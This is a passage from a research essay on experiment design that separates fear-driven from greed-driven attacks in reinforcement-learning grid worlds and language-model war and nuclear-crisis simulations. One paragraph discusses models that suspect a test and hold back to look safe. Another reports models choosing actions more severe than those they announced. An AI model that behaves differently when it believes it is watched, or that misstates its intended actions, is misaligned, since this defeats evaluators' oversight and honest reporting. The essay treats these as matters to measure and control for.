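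The instructions for the 176 students avoided words such as "attack", "defence" and "opponent". In experiments on abstraction in survey design, Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues found that adding contextual detail weakened treatment effects. A language model reading a vivid story about two farmers is therefore not being tested under the same conditions as a student looking at a plain button.

People also make mistakes, so an agent can match human rates and still play badly. In Yoder and Haynes's game with high trust and stakes of 0.6, benign players who defected in the first round gave up about 26 cents on average, and an agent that did the same would have matched people by repeating their mistake. Each result therefore needs to be compared both with what people did and with what would have paid best given the counterpart's actual behaviour. In the 2017 strike game, an agent that knew the human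 strike rate and maximised only its earnings would never strike, while 19% of people did.

People also come to the experiment with expectations about strangers that they formed elsewhere. A reinforcement-learning agent gets its expectations from the population it trained with, so the experimenter can produce almost any attack rate by changing that population. An experimenter who matched the human rate this way would learn little about why people attack. The comparison is more informative if the experimenter fixes the training population before comparing attack rates, using the proportions that the human players were told.

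The participants were also students rather than political leaders, although this may matter less than it seems. In a review of 162 pairs of matched experimental treatments, Kertzer (2022) found that political scientists overstate the differences between the decisions of elites and of the public. For software agents, it matters more whether a belief leads to the same act as it does in people. People who struck first were more worried about being struck than people who waited. An agent could match their strike rate but attribute the same hostility to its opponent whether it struck or not, and its attacks would then need a different explanation.

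## Running the test in grid worlds with scarce resources and territory

Ben makes only one decision in the well game, but agents in a grid world spend hundreds of steps walking, gathering and aiming, and the experimenter has to pick out the hostile acts. In early experiments of this kind, agents fought more when food was scarce. But attacking often benefited the attacker regardless of what the victim intended, so the fights are not evidence of either failure. A few changes to the rules would make these games much more informative.

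### Two early experiments

In *Gathering*, the apple game described earlier, two hits with the beam removed a player from the game for a set number of steps. Leibo and colleagues measured aggressiveness as the number of shots divided by the time both players were in play. After 40 million training steps, agents were most aggressive when apples grew back slowly and removed players stayed out for a long time. Agents did not learn to attack when apples were very plentiful.

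Leibo and colleagues then treated each trained policy as a single choice. They paired policies from plentiful settings with policies from scarce ones, and used the average rewards as R, P, S and T. A game is a *sequential social dilemma* if whole policies produce the incentives of a social dilemma. When Gathering was one, its payoffs were usually those of a prisoner's dilemma. Greed was a motive for aggression because an agent could remove its rival and take every apple. Fear was also a motive, because an agent that never fired could not stop a rival that did, whereas two aggressive agents took turns removing each other and each had some time alone with the apples.

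In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), Perolat, Beattie and colleagues put larger groups in an orchard where apples grow back only near other apples. Agents could fire a beam, and a single hit removed an agent for 25 steps. For roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents learned to find apples and to stop using the beam. They then became so good at harvesting that they stripped the orchard, and at the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 they learned to shoot each other, at first only when apples were very scarce. The harvest recovered because removed agents could not pick apples.

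Harvests were therefore larger when there was more fighting, so the number of attacks is a poor measure of harm in this game. Perolat and colleagues measured peace by the average number of agents in play at each step, which does not distinguish one-sided attacks from retaliation. With 12 agents and 1,000 steps, 40 removals lower the average from 12 to 11, whether one agent shot passive neighbours 40 times or pairs of agents kept retaliating against each other.

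In one variation, Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of 12 agents, so it had no reason to fear a shot. This resembles the strike game in which only one player has a working button. People with the only working button almost never struck, but this agent used the beam to keep the others out of part of the map. Competition for apples was therefore enough to produce attacks. The agent harvested its territory sustainably and collected more apples than the other agents. When all the agents had beams, walled regions with a single entrance made it easier to keep others out, and rewards became more unequal.

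### How scarcity hides the motive

In both games, an agent uses the same beam to seize apples, to protect its own patch and to disable a rival that might be about to shoot. Scarcity adds to the problem because it makes shooting profitable in itself. Suppose two agents share a patch equally, each can pick at most 0.5 apples a step, aiming takes five steps and a hit removes the rival for 25. These numbers are invented:

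| | Scarce apples | Plentiful apples |
|---|---|---|
| Apples that grow per step | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Harvest per step when sharing | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Harvest per step when alone | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Extra apples from removing the rival | 5 | 0 |
| Apples missed while aiming | 1 | 2.5 |
| Net gain from attacking | 4 | −2.5 |
| Apples lost if the rival attacks | 5 | 12.5 |

When apples are scarce, an agent gains 4 by attacking a rival it knows is peaceful. Reassurance would not prevent this attack, so it is not a spiral failure. It is a deterrence failure only if expecting resistance would have stopped the agent. In the orchard, the prospect of being shot may not have been enough to do so. After 3,000 episodes, an agent there did better with a policy that used the beam than with one that did not, regardless of how many other agents used it.

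Plentiful apples remove the motive of greed in this example, but they also mean that an agent loses more when it is removed. A security-seeking agent should then strike first if it thinks the chance of an attack is above 20%, or 2.5/12.5 (ignoring what the rival does when it returns). A plentiful setting is therefore the better place to study fear. An experimenter who saw less fighting there might think that plenty had reassured the agents, when it had only removed the gain from theft.

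In the orchard, the agents' own harvesting also determines how scarce apples are. Peaceful agents that pick too fast create scarcity, which encourages attacks. Gathering is easier to interpret in this respect because its apples return after a fixed time.

### Invasion without protection

The *Civilization Game* in Long's (2019) undergraduate thesis, *Escaping the State of Nature*, is about mistrust. It is based on Thomas Hobbes's account of life without government, in which people attack partly because they expect others to attack them. Players take turns moving on a small grid. On its turn, a player earns a point for each square it holds, gains 10 for entering another player's territory, and loses 25 if another player has entered its own. Apart from the effect of squares changing hands, each invasion lowers the two players' combined score by 15 points. Four Q-learning agents on a 4 × 4 board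 did barely better than players that moved at random.

Players have reason to fear the losses from invasion, but invading first does little to protect them because the victim stays in play and can invade back on its next turn. Players also have no way to arm, and they all have the same rewards.

Long added mechanisms inspired by Hobbes to make the players cooperate. One, which Long describes as a way to reduce mistrust, updates every player's estimates after each move as if they had all made it. This gives players more experience to learn from but no information about what the others want. Another mechanism is a "Sovereign" that gives each player 10 points when a majority votes to defer to it. More cooperation under these rules could therefore come from faster learning or different payoffs, whereas a disclosure condition would change only what the players know.

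### The opponents in Melting Pot

The Territory games in Melting Pot come closer to what a crossed design needs. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes three maps on which players claim walls by painting them. The paint takes 25 steps to dry, and each dry wall then rewards its owner at random, at a rate of 0.01 per step. Two hits with a beam destroy a wall for good or remove a player for the rest of the episode, which frees all the player's walls.

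If each reward is one point, a player with 20 walls and 500 steps left expects another 100 points and loses them all if a neighbour removes that player. The neighbour could gain up to 95 points by repainting the walls. Greed and fear are both strong in the unmodified game, so either could motivate an attack.

In *Territory: Rooms*, nine players start in separate rooms. Agapiou and colleagues warn that one invasion can "spiral out of control", because a player that invades a neighbour leaves its own room undefended and tempts others to invade it. They are describing opportunism rather than a spiral failure, because no player has to misread a defensive move.

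Melting Pot tests trained agents with unfamiliar *background* agents, some of which could serve as opponents or defenders:

| Background agent | Behaviour | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressor | Invades neighbours and claims their walls | A dangerous neighbour during training |
| Passive agent | Does nothing, even when attacked | The defenceless test partner |
| Tolerant neighbour (*Inside Out* map only) | Claims a moderate territory and sometimes defends itself | A starting point for a conciliatory defender |

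The aggressors may not be greedy. Agapiou and colleagues gave them only the game's normal rewards, but trained them alongside agents that earned extra reward for using the beam. An aggressor trained this way could have learned either to invade for profit or to attack before the others did. The experimenter would have to test it with the harmless, defenceless and armed partners described earlier before calling it greedy.

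Territory also lacks a greedy agent that backs down when it meets resistance. Another Melting Pot game, based on Chicken, has a partner that is closer to the greedy Ben. This partner exploits the other player until punished, then switches to tit-for-tat.

Melting Pot's main score is the average reward of the agents under test, so it can't replace a record of who attacked whom. Agapiou and colleagues note that on the *Open* map with eight passive players, a rational agent might remove them all and claim every wall. A very aggressive agent could therefore score highly there. Their baseline results come from three training runs per game, far fewer than the 22 per cell estimated earlier.

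Researchers have continued to build on these games, often to study other questions. *SocialJax* (2025) is a newer suite of sequential social dilemmas, and *Beyond the high score* (2025) analysed what 51 Melting Pot scenarios required of the 26 entries in a contest. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had two players in Territory: Rooms race to claim the first wall. It also recorded which player each beam hit in a harvesting game, which is the kind of record needed to test for spiral and deterrence failures.

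### Adapting Territory: Rooms

An experimenter could turn Territory: Rooms into a crossed design as follows:

1. Put Ana and Ben in adjoining rooms with no other players, so that nobody else can take advantage of their fight.
2. Make removal temporary. Its length then controls how much each player loses in a fight.
3. Let Ana build a turret on the shared wall. Building it takes ten steps, Ben can see it, and once finished it can fire into his room unless he destroys it first. She resists invasions with her ordinary beam, equally well with or without the turret.
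4. In half of the runs, give Ben a shield that stops the turret and the beam but cannot hurt Ana.
5. Set Ben's type through his rewards. The greedy Ben earns points for walls he takes in Ana's room, and the security-seeking Ben earns nothing for them.
6. Vary the number of walls in Ben's own room, drawing this number separately from his type.
7. Hide Ana's aims and resolve from Ben, except in disclosure conditions.

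The turret has the same role as the valve, so Ben again has to train with a mixture of Anas. *Territory Paint Wars* (2026) has a partial precedent in an action that locks the tile a player is standing on. Both players can see every lock. But whoever holds more tiles wins, so neither player can prefer peace.

The shield tests Ben's motive the same way as the lock suggested for the strike game. The other runs have to leave it out, because a shield that always worked would remove his reason to strike first.

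Varying the walls separately shows whether the effect of Ana's posture depends on scarcity. Ben loses more income while out of play when he has many walls, so the experimenter has to recalculate both thresholds for each level of scarcity. Using two levels doubles the number of cells from four to eight. At 22 runs per cell, the experiment needs 176 training runs, before adding the shield or any disclosure.

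The players' colours should also change at random between episodes. In *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rachum, Nakar and colleagues, 2024), groups of six agents repeatedly played Chicken in random pairs. In each pair, one agent typically learned to attack and the other to give way. This depended on the agents being able to recognise each other. If Ben recognises Ana and she always yields to him, his attack is not a deterrence failure, because he correctly expects her to yield.

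### What to count

The experimenter needs a log of every hit, turret, invasion and damaged wall, with the step at which it happened and the players involved. Three counts are particularly useful:

- **First strikes before any provocation:** Ben hits Ana, damages her property or invades her room before she has done any of these things to him.
- **Strikes after arming:** Ben makes a first strike within 50 steps of Ana finishing the turret.
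- **Invasions after disarming:** Ben makes a first strike by entering Ana's room and painting or destroying a wall, within 50 steps of her taking the turret down.

Building a turret does not count as provocation, because the experiment tests whether Ben treats it as one. As in the original crossed design, only the first strike in an episode counts. The log should also include missed shots, because a near miss may provoke retaliation.

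Ben might have attacked when he did even if Ana hadn't armed, so the experimenter needs comparison runs in which her posture stays the same. Ana starts with a turret in half of the runs and without one in the other half. At step 200, the experimenter drops any run in which fighting has already begun, and the program randomly selects whether Ana changes her posture in each remaining run. Because the runs are dropped before the random choice, dropping them cannot favour either side of the comparison.

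### Reading the counts

Suppose each figure in the table below is the number of first strikes or invasions in 100 independent runs that were still peaceful at step 200. The figures are invented, and the last row describes a Ben from a badly designed game in which attacking always pays:

| Ben's type | Strikes after Ana arms | Strikes if she stays unarmed | Invasions after Ana disarms | Invasions if she stays armed |
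|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking | 34 | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Greedy | 12 | 31 | 41 | 13 |
| Attacking always pays | 46 | 44 | 47 | 45 |

Arming raises the security-seeking Ben's strike rate by 25 percentage points and lowers the greedy Ben's by 19, each with a 95% interval of about ±11 points. Disarming raises the greedy Ben's invasion rate by 28 points (±12) and has no clear effect on the security-seeking Ben's.

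The Ben in the last row attacks most often, but his attacks are the least informative because his behaviour barely changes with Ana's posture. Neither firmness nor conciliation would have helped much. An experimenter who measured only total attacks, as in a study of scarcity, would have thought he was the most important case.

The first two rows match the theory's prediction, but the experimenter still needs the disclosure conditions to find out whether Ben was mistaken. If telling the security-seeking Ben that Ana is peaceful cut his strikes from 34 to 12 when she arms, about 65% of the original strikes would be spiral failures. If telling the greedy Ben that she will resist cut his invasions from 41 to 16 when she disarms, about 61% of the original invasions would be deterrence failures.

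Ben's first strikes before step 200 should be analyzed separately because they show how aggressive he is before Ana's posture changes. A high number may mean that he started out suspicious or that attacking earns more reward than the designer intended.

### From small policies to other agents

The agents in Gathering had small networks, with two hidden layers of 32 units each by default. Leibo and colleagues found that larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In *Wolfpack*, where two wolves can earn more by catching their prey together, larger networks made agents more cooperative, because hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. These opposite results don't support a general rule about whether more capable agents are more peaceful. An agent that rarely attacks may just be bad at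 aiming, which is another reason to test it with a defenceless partner first.

Other training settings also affect how often agents attack. In Gathering, agents that gave more weight to future rewards attacked more, since the benefit of removing a rival comes only later. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, apparently because they became better at dodging. The two types of Ben should therefore have the same network size, discount factor and memory size, or the experimenter may mistake a difference in skill or patience for a difference in motive.

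Results may not even carry over between groups trained in the same way. The 300 populations that Rachum and colleagues trained developed 248 different dominance hierarchies. Almost all of them had a clear ranking, but which agent ranked first was largely arbitrary.

The reasoning about payoffs is more likely than any attack rate to carry over to other kinds of agents. In the scarce example, an agent that is rewarded for apples and can aim will gain from removing a peaceful rival, whatever kind of network it has. Findings about misreading are harder to generalise, because a small policy learns about turrets only from the Anas it trained with, while a language model may already associate turrets with war.

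A reasonable next step would be to repeat the test with larger networks, a different learning algorithm and defenders from separate training runs, and check whether both posture effects keep their signs. The test could also be run with language models. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put several of them on a 30 × 30 grid, where each agent saw only the 5 × 5 area around it and died if it ran out of energy. Giving the learning agents and the language models the same map would let an experimenter count the same events for each. If arming provoked the security-seeking Ben and deterred the greedy one in both cases, it would be hard to attribute the result to the small size of the networks.

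## Running the test with language-model agents

Several researchers have set language models against each other in simulated conflicts. These experiments are quick to run because the models need no training in the game, and they also produce a written record of each agent's reasons. But none of the simulations below varied both the opponent's motive and the defender's posture, so they show how often models fight but not which mistake, if any, started the fight.

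### Attacks that pay whatever the partner intends

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, ran 320 games with GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini. In each period the agents chose between attacking and doing nothing, and the game ended as soon as anyone attacked. It could last ten periods, but in the baseline version the agents knew only that the number was unknown. One variation added a third agent, another announced the ten-period limit, and another let the agents post messages. The table gives the share of games that ended in war, with 20 games for each model in each version:

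| Model | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Each change moved all the models in the same direction, apart from Sonnet, which had no baseline wars for messages to prevent.

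Chupilkin calls the game a security dilemma, but its payoffs have the order of a prisoner's dilemma. The prompt ranked the outcomes for every agent, from best to worst: attacking while the other did nothing, mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked. Greed and fear therefore both favoured attacking. The agents had no way to arm, so neither could mistake the other's defences for a threat. The first attack ended the game before the victim could resist, so an attacker could not underestimate the victim's resolve.

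The timing is also a problem, because 51 of the 52 baseline wars began in the first period, before either agent had seen the other act. Any expectations the agents had of each other must have come from the prompt or their training.

The prompt ranked the outcomes without giving them numbers, because Chupilkin wanted to avoid an arbitrary scale. This left open whether the payoffs from peaceful periods add up. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, points accumulate, and nothing follows an attack. Ten peaceful periods then earn 30 points and a surprise attack at the start earns 4, so an agent would attack only out of fear. An agent that counted only the final period would be greedy, since a surprise attack is worth 4 points and peace is worth 3. In its notes, Sonnet compared repeated second-best outcomes with a single best one, while GPT-5 wrote about avoiding the worst payoff.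 The large gap between their war rates may therefore come from different readings of the rules rather than different levels of trust.

The missing numbers also make the result for games with a known end harder to explain. Chupilkin attributes it to backward induction, the argument that attacking is best in the last period, so it is best in the one before, and so on back to the start. With the points above, this argument fails at the first step back. An agent that holds back in period 9 and fights in period 10 earns 3 + 2 = 5, more than the 4 it would get by attacking in period 9. The argument does work if a surprise attack is worth 6. Yet 60 of the 80 games ended in the first period. The models may have reproduced a familiar argument about prisoner's dilemmas, where play continues after a defection, whether or not it applied here.

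When agents could send messages, the whole reduction in wars came in the first period, when wars fell from 51 to 33. Agents could not read each other's messages until the second period, so the content of the messages cannot have caused the reduction. Either the prospect of talking or the mention of messages in the prompt made the agents less likely to go to war. This weakens what looks like the best evidence that reassurance works, along with Chupilkin's explanation that the messages built trust.

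### Forecasts in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next action, announced an action of its own and then chose one, which could be different. The 30 options ran from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions, but Payne gave each option a score between −95 and 1,000 and used the scores to measure how far the predictions missed:

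| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average size of error | 85 | 97 | 149 |
| Average of actual minus predicted | −6 | +43 | −55 |
| Predictions within 50 points | 66% | 59% | 51% |
| Predictions at least 200 points too low | 6% | 11% | 8% |
| Average error when too low | 172 | 135 | 179 |

A positive figure in the second row means opponents were more aggressive than the model predicted. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, while Gemini tended to overestimate it. Claude's errors nearly cancelled out, but its underestimates were larger on average than GPT-5.2's.

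A forecast of the next move mixes attributed hostility with perceived resolve, so forecast errors alone don't show that Gemini is prone to spirals or GPT-5.2 to being exploited. A defender that predicts too little aggression has underestimated its opponent's hostility, while an aggressor that makes the same error has underestimated its opponent's resolve. Payne always made State A the aggressor and had the models play both sides, so splitting the forecasts by role would be an easy improvement.

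The scale is also very uneven. Mistaking a threat of nuclear use for actual use is an error of one step but 100 points. Predicting a diplomatic protest when the opponent sends troops across the border is an error of five steps but only 47 points, so it counts as accurate in the table. Measuring errors in steps, or checking whether each model predicted the first use of force, might rank the models differently.

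Better forecasts still wouldn't have revealed a spiral failure, because neither side had a reason to prefer peace. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and its gain was the opponent's loss. Much of the hostility also came from the briefings. State A's leader read that the opponent was erratic, with a "dangerously high" tolerance for risk, and in one scenario each side read that the other was about to launch a nuclear strike. Gemini started a strategic nuclear war by the fourth turn of a game with that scenario. Any fear it had came from the briefing rather than from misreading a defensive move.

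The closest thing to a deterrence failure involves GPT-5.2, whose restraint apparently encouraged its opponents. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. In one game with a deadline, Gemini dismissed GPT-5.2's warnings as a bluff just before GPT-5.2 launched a series of nuclear strikes. Gemini's underestimate of GPT-5.2's resolve can't have started the conflict, which had already lasted 18 turns. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios from the open-ended ones, so it is hard to say what changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

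Payne also included accidents, giving each nuclear-level action a 5% to 15% chance of becoming one to three steps more severe. Only the player responsible was informed that the result was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model disclosed one to its opponent, and opponents treated them as deliberate. Payne compares this to people's tendency to attribute others' actions to character and overlook their circumstances. But the opponents' interpretation may have been reasonable, because above the lowest levels, Claude exceeded its announced action in 60% to 70% of its moves, far more than accidents could explain. Showing opponents the intended action in half of the games would distinguish a bias from a sensible inference.

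### Less escalation is not always better

Much of this work follows a simulation by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which eight imaginary nations, all run by the same language model, chose from 27 actions on each of 14 days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reports that all five models tested escalated at first. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, but that most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

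Elbaum and Panter repeated the simulation's neutral scenario with a small model, Mistral-7B, to see whether simple changes would make it escalate less. They scored actions from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack and ran each version ten times. Lowering the *temperature*, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, from 1 to 0.01 reduced the average score from 6.37 to 3.33. With the temperature back at 1, asking the model to write privately about balancing its objectives against the risk of provoking others reduced the score to 4.61, and asking it to write about de-escalation reduced the score to 2.76. Giving the model a 50-word summary of research on escalation made little difference.

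These results are useful to anyone who wants a calmer model, but a low score is good only if the danger is a spiral. A nation that stops arming while facing a greedy neighbour also lowers its score. Every nation received the same treatment, so the experiment can't show what happens to one conciliatory nation among aggressive ones. Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that their set-up doesn't measure whether nations achieved their objectives. An experimenter could test whether the de-escalation prompt is safe by giving it to Ana alone and pairing her with both types of Ben.

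### A crossed version for language models

The well game needs some changes before language models can play it:

1. Describe the game in neutral terms. Two operators share a supply, the valve is "module K", and letters stand for the moves. Sobotka and colleagues used a similar prompt, which called the moves "action A" and "action B" and said that the other player was one of two types. Since models may favour a letter, the experimenter should reassign the letters at random in each game.
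2. Set Ben's type through his points alone, as described earlier, without adding an instruction such as "be rational". Cuhel, Za and Panos, in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, found that some model families respond to identical instructions of this kind in opposite ways.
3. Test every model and version against the harmless, defenceless and armed partners before using it.
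4. Script Ana's moves up to Ben's decision, so that the record he reads differs only in her posture. Then repeat the test with defenders played by another language model, using moves saved from earlier games and assigned to Bens at random.
5. Before each move, ask for Ben's beliefs privately. Send the same text in three separate requests, one for his attributed hostility, one for his perceived resolve and one for his move. None of the three includes the answers to the others.
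6. Run every cell with nothing disclosed, with Ana's type disclosed, with her resolve disclosed, and with an irrelevant true sentence.
7. Write about 40 paraphrases of the game, and use all of them in every condition.
8. Keep the temperature and model version fixed, and randomise the order in which the prompt lists the moves.

The third step matters because models start a game with existing tendencies. Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* and found cooperation rates from 1.5% to 71.5%, with unpredictable shifts between versions. The newest Google models cooperated until punishment became impossible and then defected, much as a greedy Ben should. Anthropic's frontier models still cooperated in 57% of final rounds, so one of them might not act greedily even when doing so would earn it more points.

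The size of the payoffs can also change how a model plays. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying every payoff by 100 often changes a model's play, although it should make no difference to an agent that maximises its points. Across ten payoff scales, nine of the fifteen pairs of models it compared had negatively correlated cooperation rates, so no single scale suits every model. Running the partner tests at two scales would detect this effect.

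Other experiments have used scripted histories. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) writes out nine rounds of a crisis in advance and asks the model only for the tenth move, so the model's earlier choices cannot affect the result. It varies only the language of the prompt; the well game would vary Ana's posture instead. For longer games, *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, 2025) had models play against 240 scripted strategies, some of which changed partway through. The models detected these changes within a few rounds, which suggests that an experimenter could also have Ana arm or disarm during a game.

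A fixed list of moves also removes the need to judge which actions are hostile. Abdurahman and colleagues let agents act freely and had a language model rate the hostility of some responses from 1 to 5. Their scale put avoidance at 3, "mildly hostile", so an agent that avoided others out of fear would have scored as more hostile than a neutral one.

A drawback of neutral wording is that Ben may not know how to interpret module K. The experimenter can tell him how earlier owners behaved, using the figures for valve owners in the well game, and leave these figures out of a second version. The difference between Ben's reported beliefs in the two versions shows how much suspicion he brings from his training, and whether it is more or less than the figures justify.

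### Why one prompt is not enough

Chupilkin did not test alternative wordings, arguing that nobody can define the population of all possible prompts and that even trivial changes may turn the game into a different one. An experimenter can still define a narrower population, such as descriptions from which independent readers recover the same moves, payoffs and information. Wording clearly matters. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites experiments in which rewording a crisis prompt, or just running it again, changed models' decisions. It also reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

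The formula used earlier for training runs can estimate how much information is lost by relying on one wording. Suppose that outcomes from the same paraphrase have a correlation of 0.3. Forty paraphrases with five replies each give 200 games per condition. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3, or 2.2, so the games carry as much information as about 91 independent ones. If all 200 used the same paraphrase, the design effect would be 60.7, and they would carry as much information as about three independent games.

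With four cells and four disclosure versions, the full experiment takes 3,200 games, or 9,600 short requests, per model. Results for different models should stay separate. In Chupilkin's baseline games, GPT-5 fought 19 times out of 20 and Sonnet never fought, so the four-model average of 65% depends mainly on which models were tested.

### Old crises and suspected tests

Language models are trained on a great deal of writing about the Cold War. Payne's simulation had a setting inspired by the years 1958 to 1962, and its leaders were a young, Harvard-educated president and an unpredictable party leader of humble origins. To the objection that the models might be copying history, Payne replies that each model kept its own style whichever side it played, and that the results included nuclear wars that no Cold War precedent would predict. This shows that the models did not all follow one script,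 but they may still have drawn on different parts of the literature, which contains many arguments for both escalation and caution.

A more direct check is to run the crossed design twice with the same payoffs, once as a missile crisis and once as the dispute over module K. If firmness provokes the security-seeking Ben only in the missile crisis, his fear probably comes from associations with missiles and not from his position in the game. Payne argues that some historical grounding is desirable, which is partly right because a model that advised a government would read about real missiles. The module K version tests how the model reasons about threats in general, while the missile version gives a better idea of how it would behave as an adviser.

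Later models may train on published prompts, so the experimenter should keep some paraphrases unpublished and check that the results hold for those too.

A model may also suspect that it is being tested. It might then hold back to look safe, or attack freely because nobody can get hurt. If this changed the attack rate by the same number of percentage points in all four cells, the interaction contrast would stay the same. But a prompt in which Ana installs a device that can cut off Ben's supply may look more like a test of aggression than one in which she doesn't. Suspicion would then differ between the firm and conciliatory cells, and its effect could be mistaken for an effect of posture. Neither Chupilkin nor Payne reports checking for this. An experimenter could check by showing each prompt to a separate copy of the model, asking how likely the prompt is to be a test, and repeating the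 analysis with paraphrases that score the same in both postures.

### Reasons that do not match choices

Chupilkin sorted the agents' private reasons by key phrases and classed 27.9% of the baseline entries as precautionary or pre-emptive. This share is not a reliable measure of fear. The lengths of the games imply about 666 entries in total, of which about 186 were in this class, but the agents attacked only 79 times, so at least 107 of the precautionary entries must have accompanied a decision to do nothing. The 28 peaceful games also supplied 560 of the entries because they lasted longest, so the percentages are weak evidence of why wars began.

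Direct questions about beliefs have a similar weakness. *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) had three models play games with hidden information, asked for their beliefs in a separate request after each move, and checked whether the move was the best reply to the stated belief. Agreement was 0.19 above chance for Qwen, 0.17 above for Mistral and 0.04 below for OLMo. Part of the mismatch may come from the prompts, because only the belief prompt told the model to assume an unexploitable opponent. The link between beliefs and moves can be stronger in simpler games. In *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, the model tended to cooperate with a tit-for-tat opponent once it had correctly identified the strategy.

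In the well game, the experimenter can check each of Ben's moves against his reported beliefs, since a security-seeking Ben should attack when he puts the chance of being attacked above 30%. If his moves match his reports no better than chance, the reports can't explain his attacks. The disclosure conditions would still be informative, because they don't rely on his reports.

Asking Ben about his beliefs in a separate request, like questioning a copy of him, keeps the questions from changing his play. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes social chain-of-thought, in which a model predicts its opponent's move before choosing its own. Researchers introduced it to help models act on their predictions, so a belief question placed just before a move could have the same effect. Payne's models made their forecasts first, saw them again when choosing an action, and had to explain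 how the two fitted together, so they may have acted on their forecasts more than they would have without the questions. An extra condition in which Ben states his beliefs and then moves in the same request would measure this effect.

### Copies that expect to choose alike

If Ana and Ben run on the same model, Ben may assume that she will do whatever he does. In a prisoner's dilemma, this can make a greedy agent look peaceful. Take the payoffs from the beginning (T = 4, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0), with which defecting gains 1 point whatever the other player does. Suppose now that an agent thinks there is a probability k that its counterpart will make the same choice as it does, and that otherwise the two choices are unrelated. Its expected gain from defecting is

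(1 − k) × 1 + k(P − R) = 1 − 3k,

so it cooperates if k is above one third. It has no fear of its counterpart and has not lost its greed.

In a study presented at an event of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Cuhel and colleagues analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. Models sometimes seemed to cooperate because they recognised a copy of themselves, but they cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices they had reason to think would match their own. Their cooperation depended on this expected match, not on the other agent's identity. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* also gave models information about how similar another agent was, and found that the models varied drastically in how they used it.

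Hiding the name of Ana's model is therefore not enough, because a prompt that includes "both players received these instructions" might already suggest that the two will choose alike. Chupilkin's prompt didn't identify the model running the other agent, and GPT-5 games still nearly always ended in war, so sharing a model doesn't produce peace by itself. In Payne's simulation, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns without either side going beyond nuclear signalling, while two copies of Claude were using nuclear weapons by the fourth turn.

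If Ben believes that Ana runs on the same model as he does, a greedy Ben who would fight back in her place may expect her to do so too, and leave her alone even when she has no valve. Counting this as successful deterrence would be a mistake, because his restraint came from his view of himself and not from Ana's posture. Using a scripted Ana, or one run by a different model, in the main test avoids most of this problem. The experimenter can then add conditions in which Ben learns, truthfully, whether Ana runs on the same model, and ask him each time how likely she is to resist.
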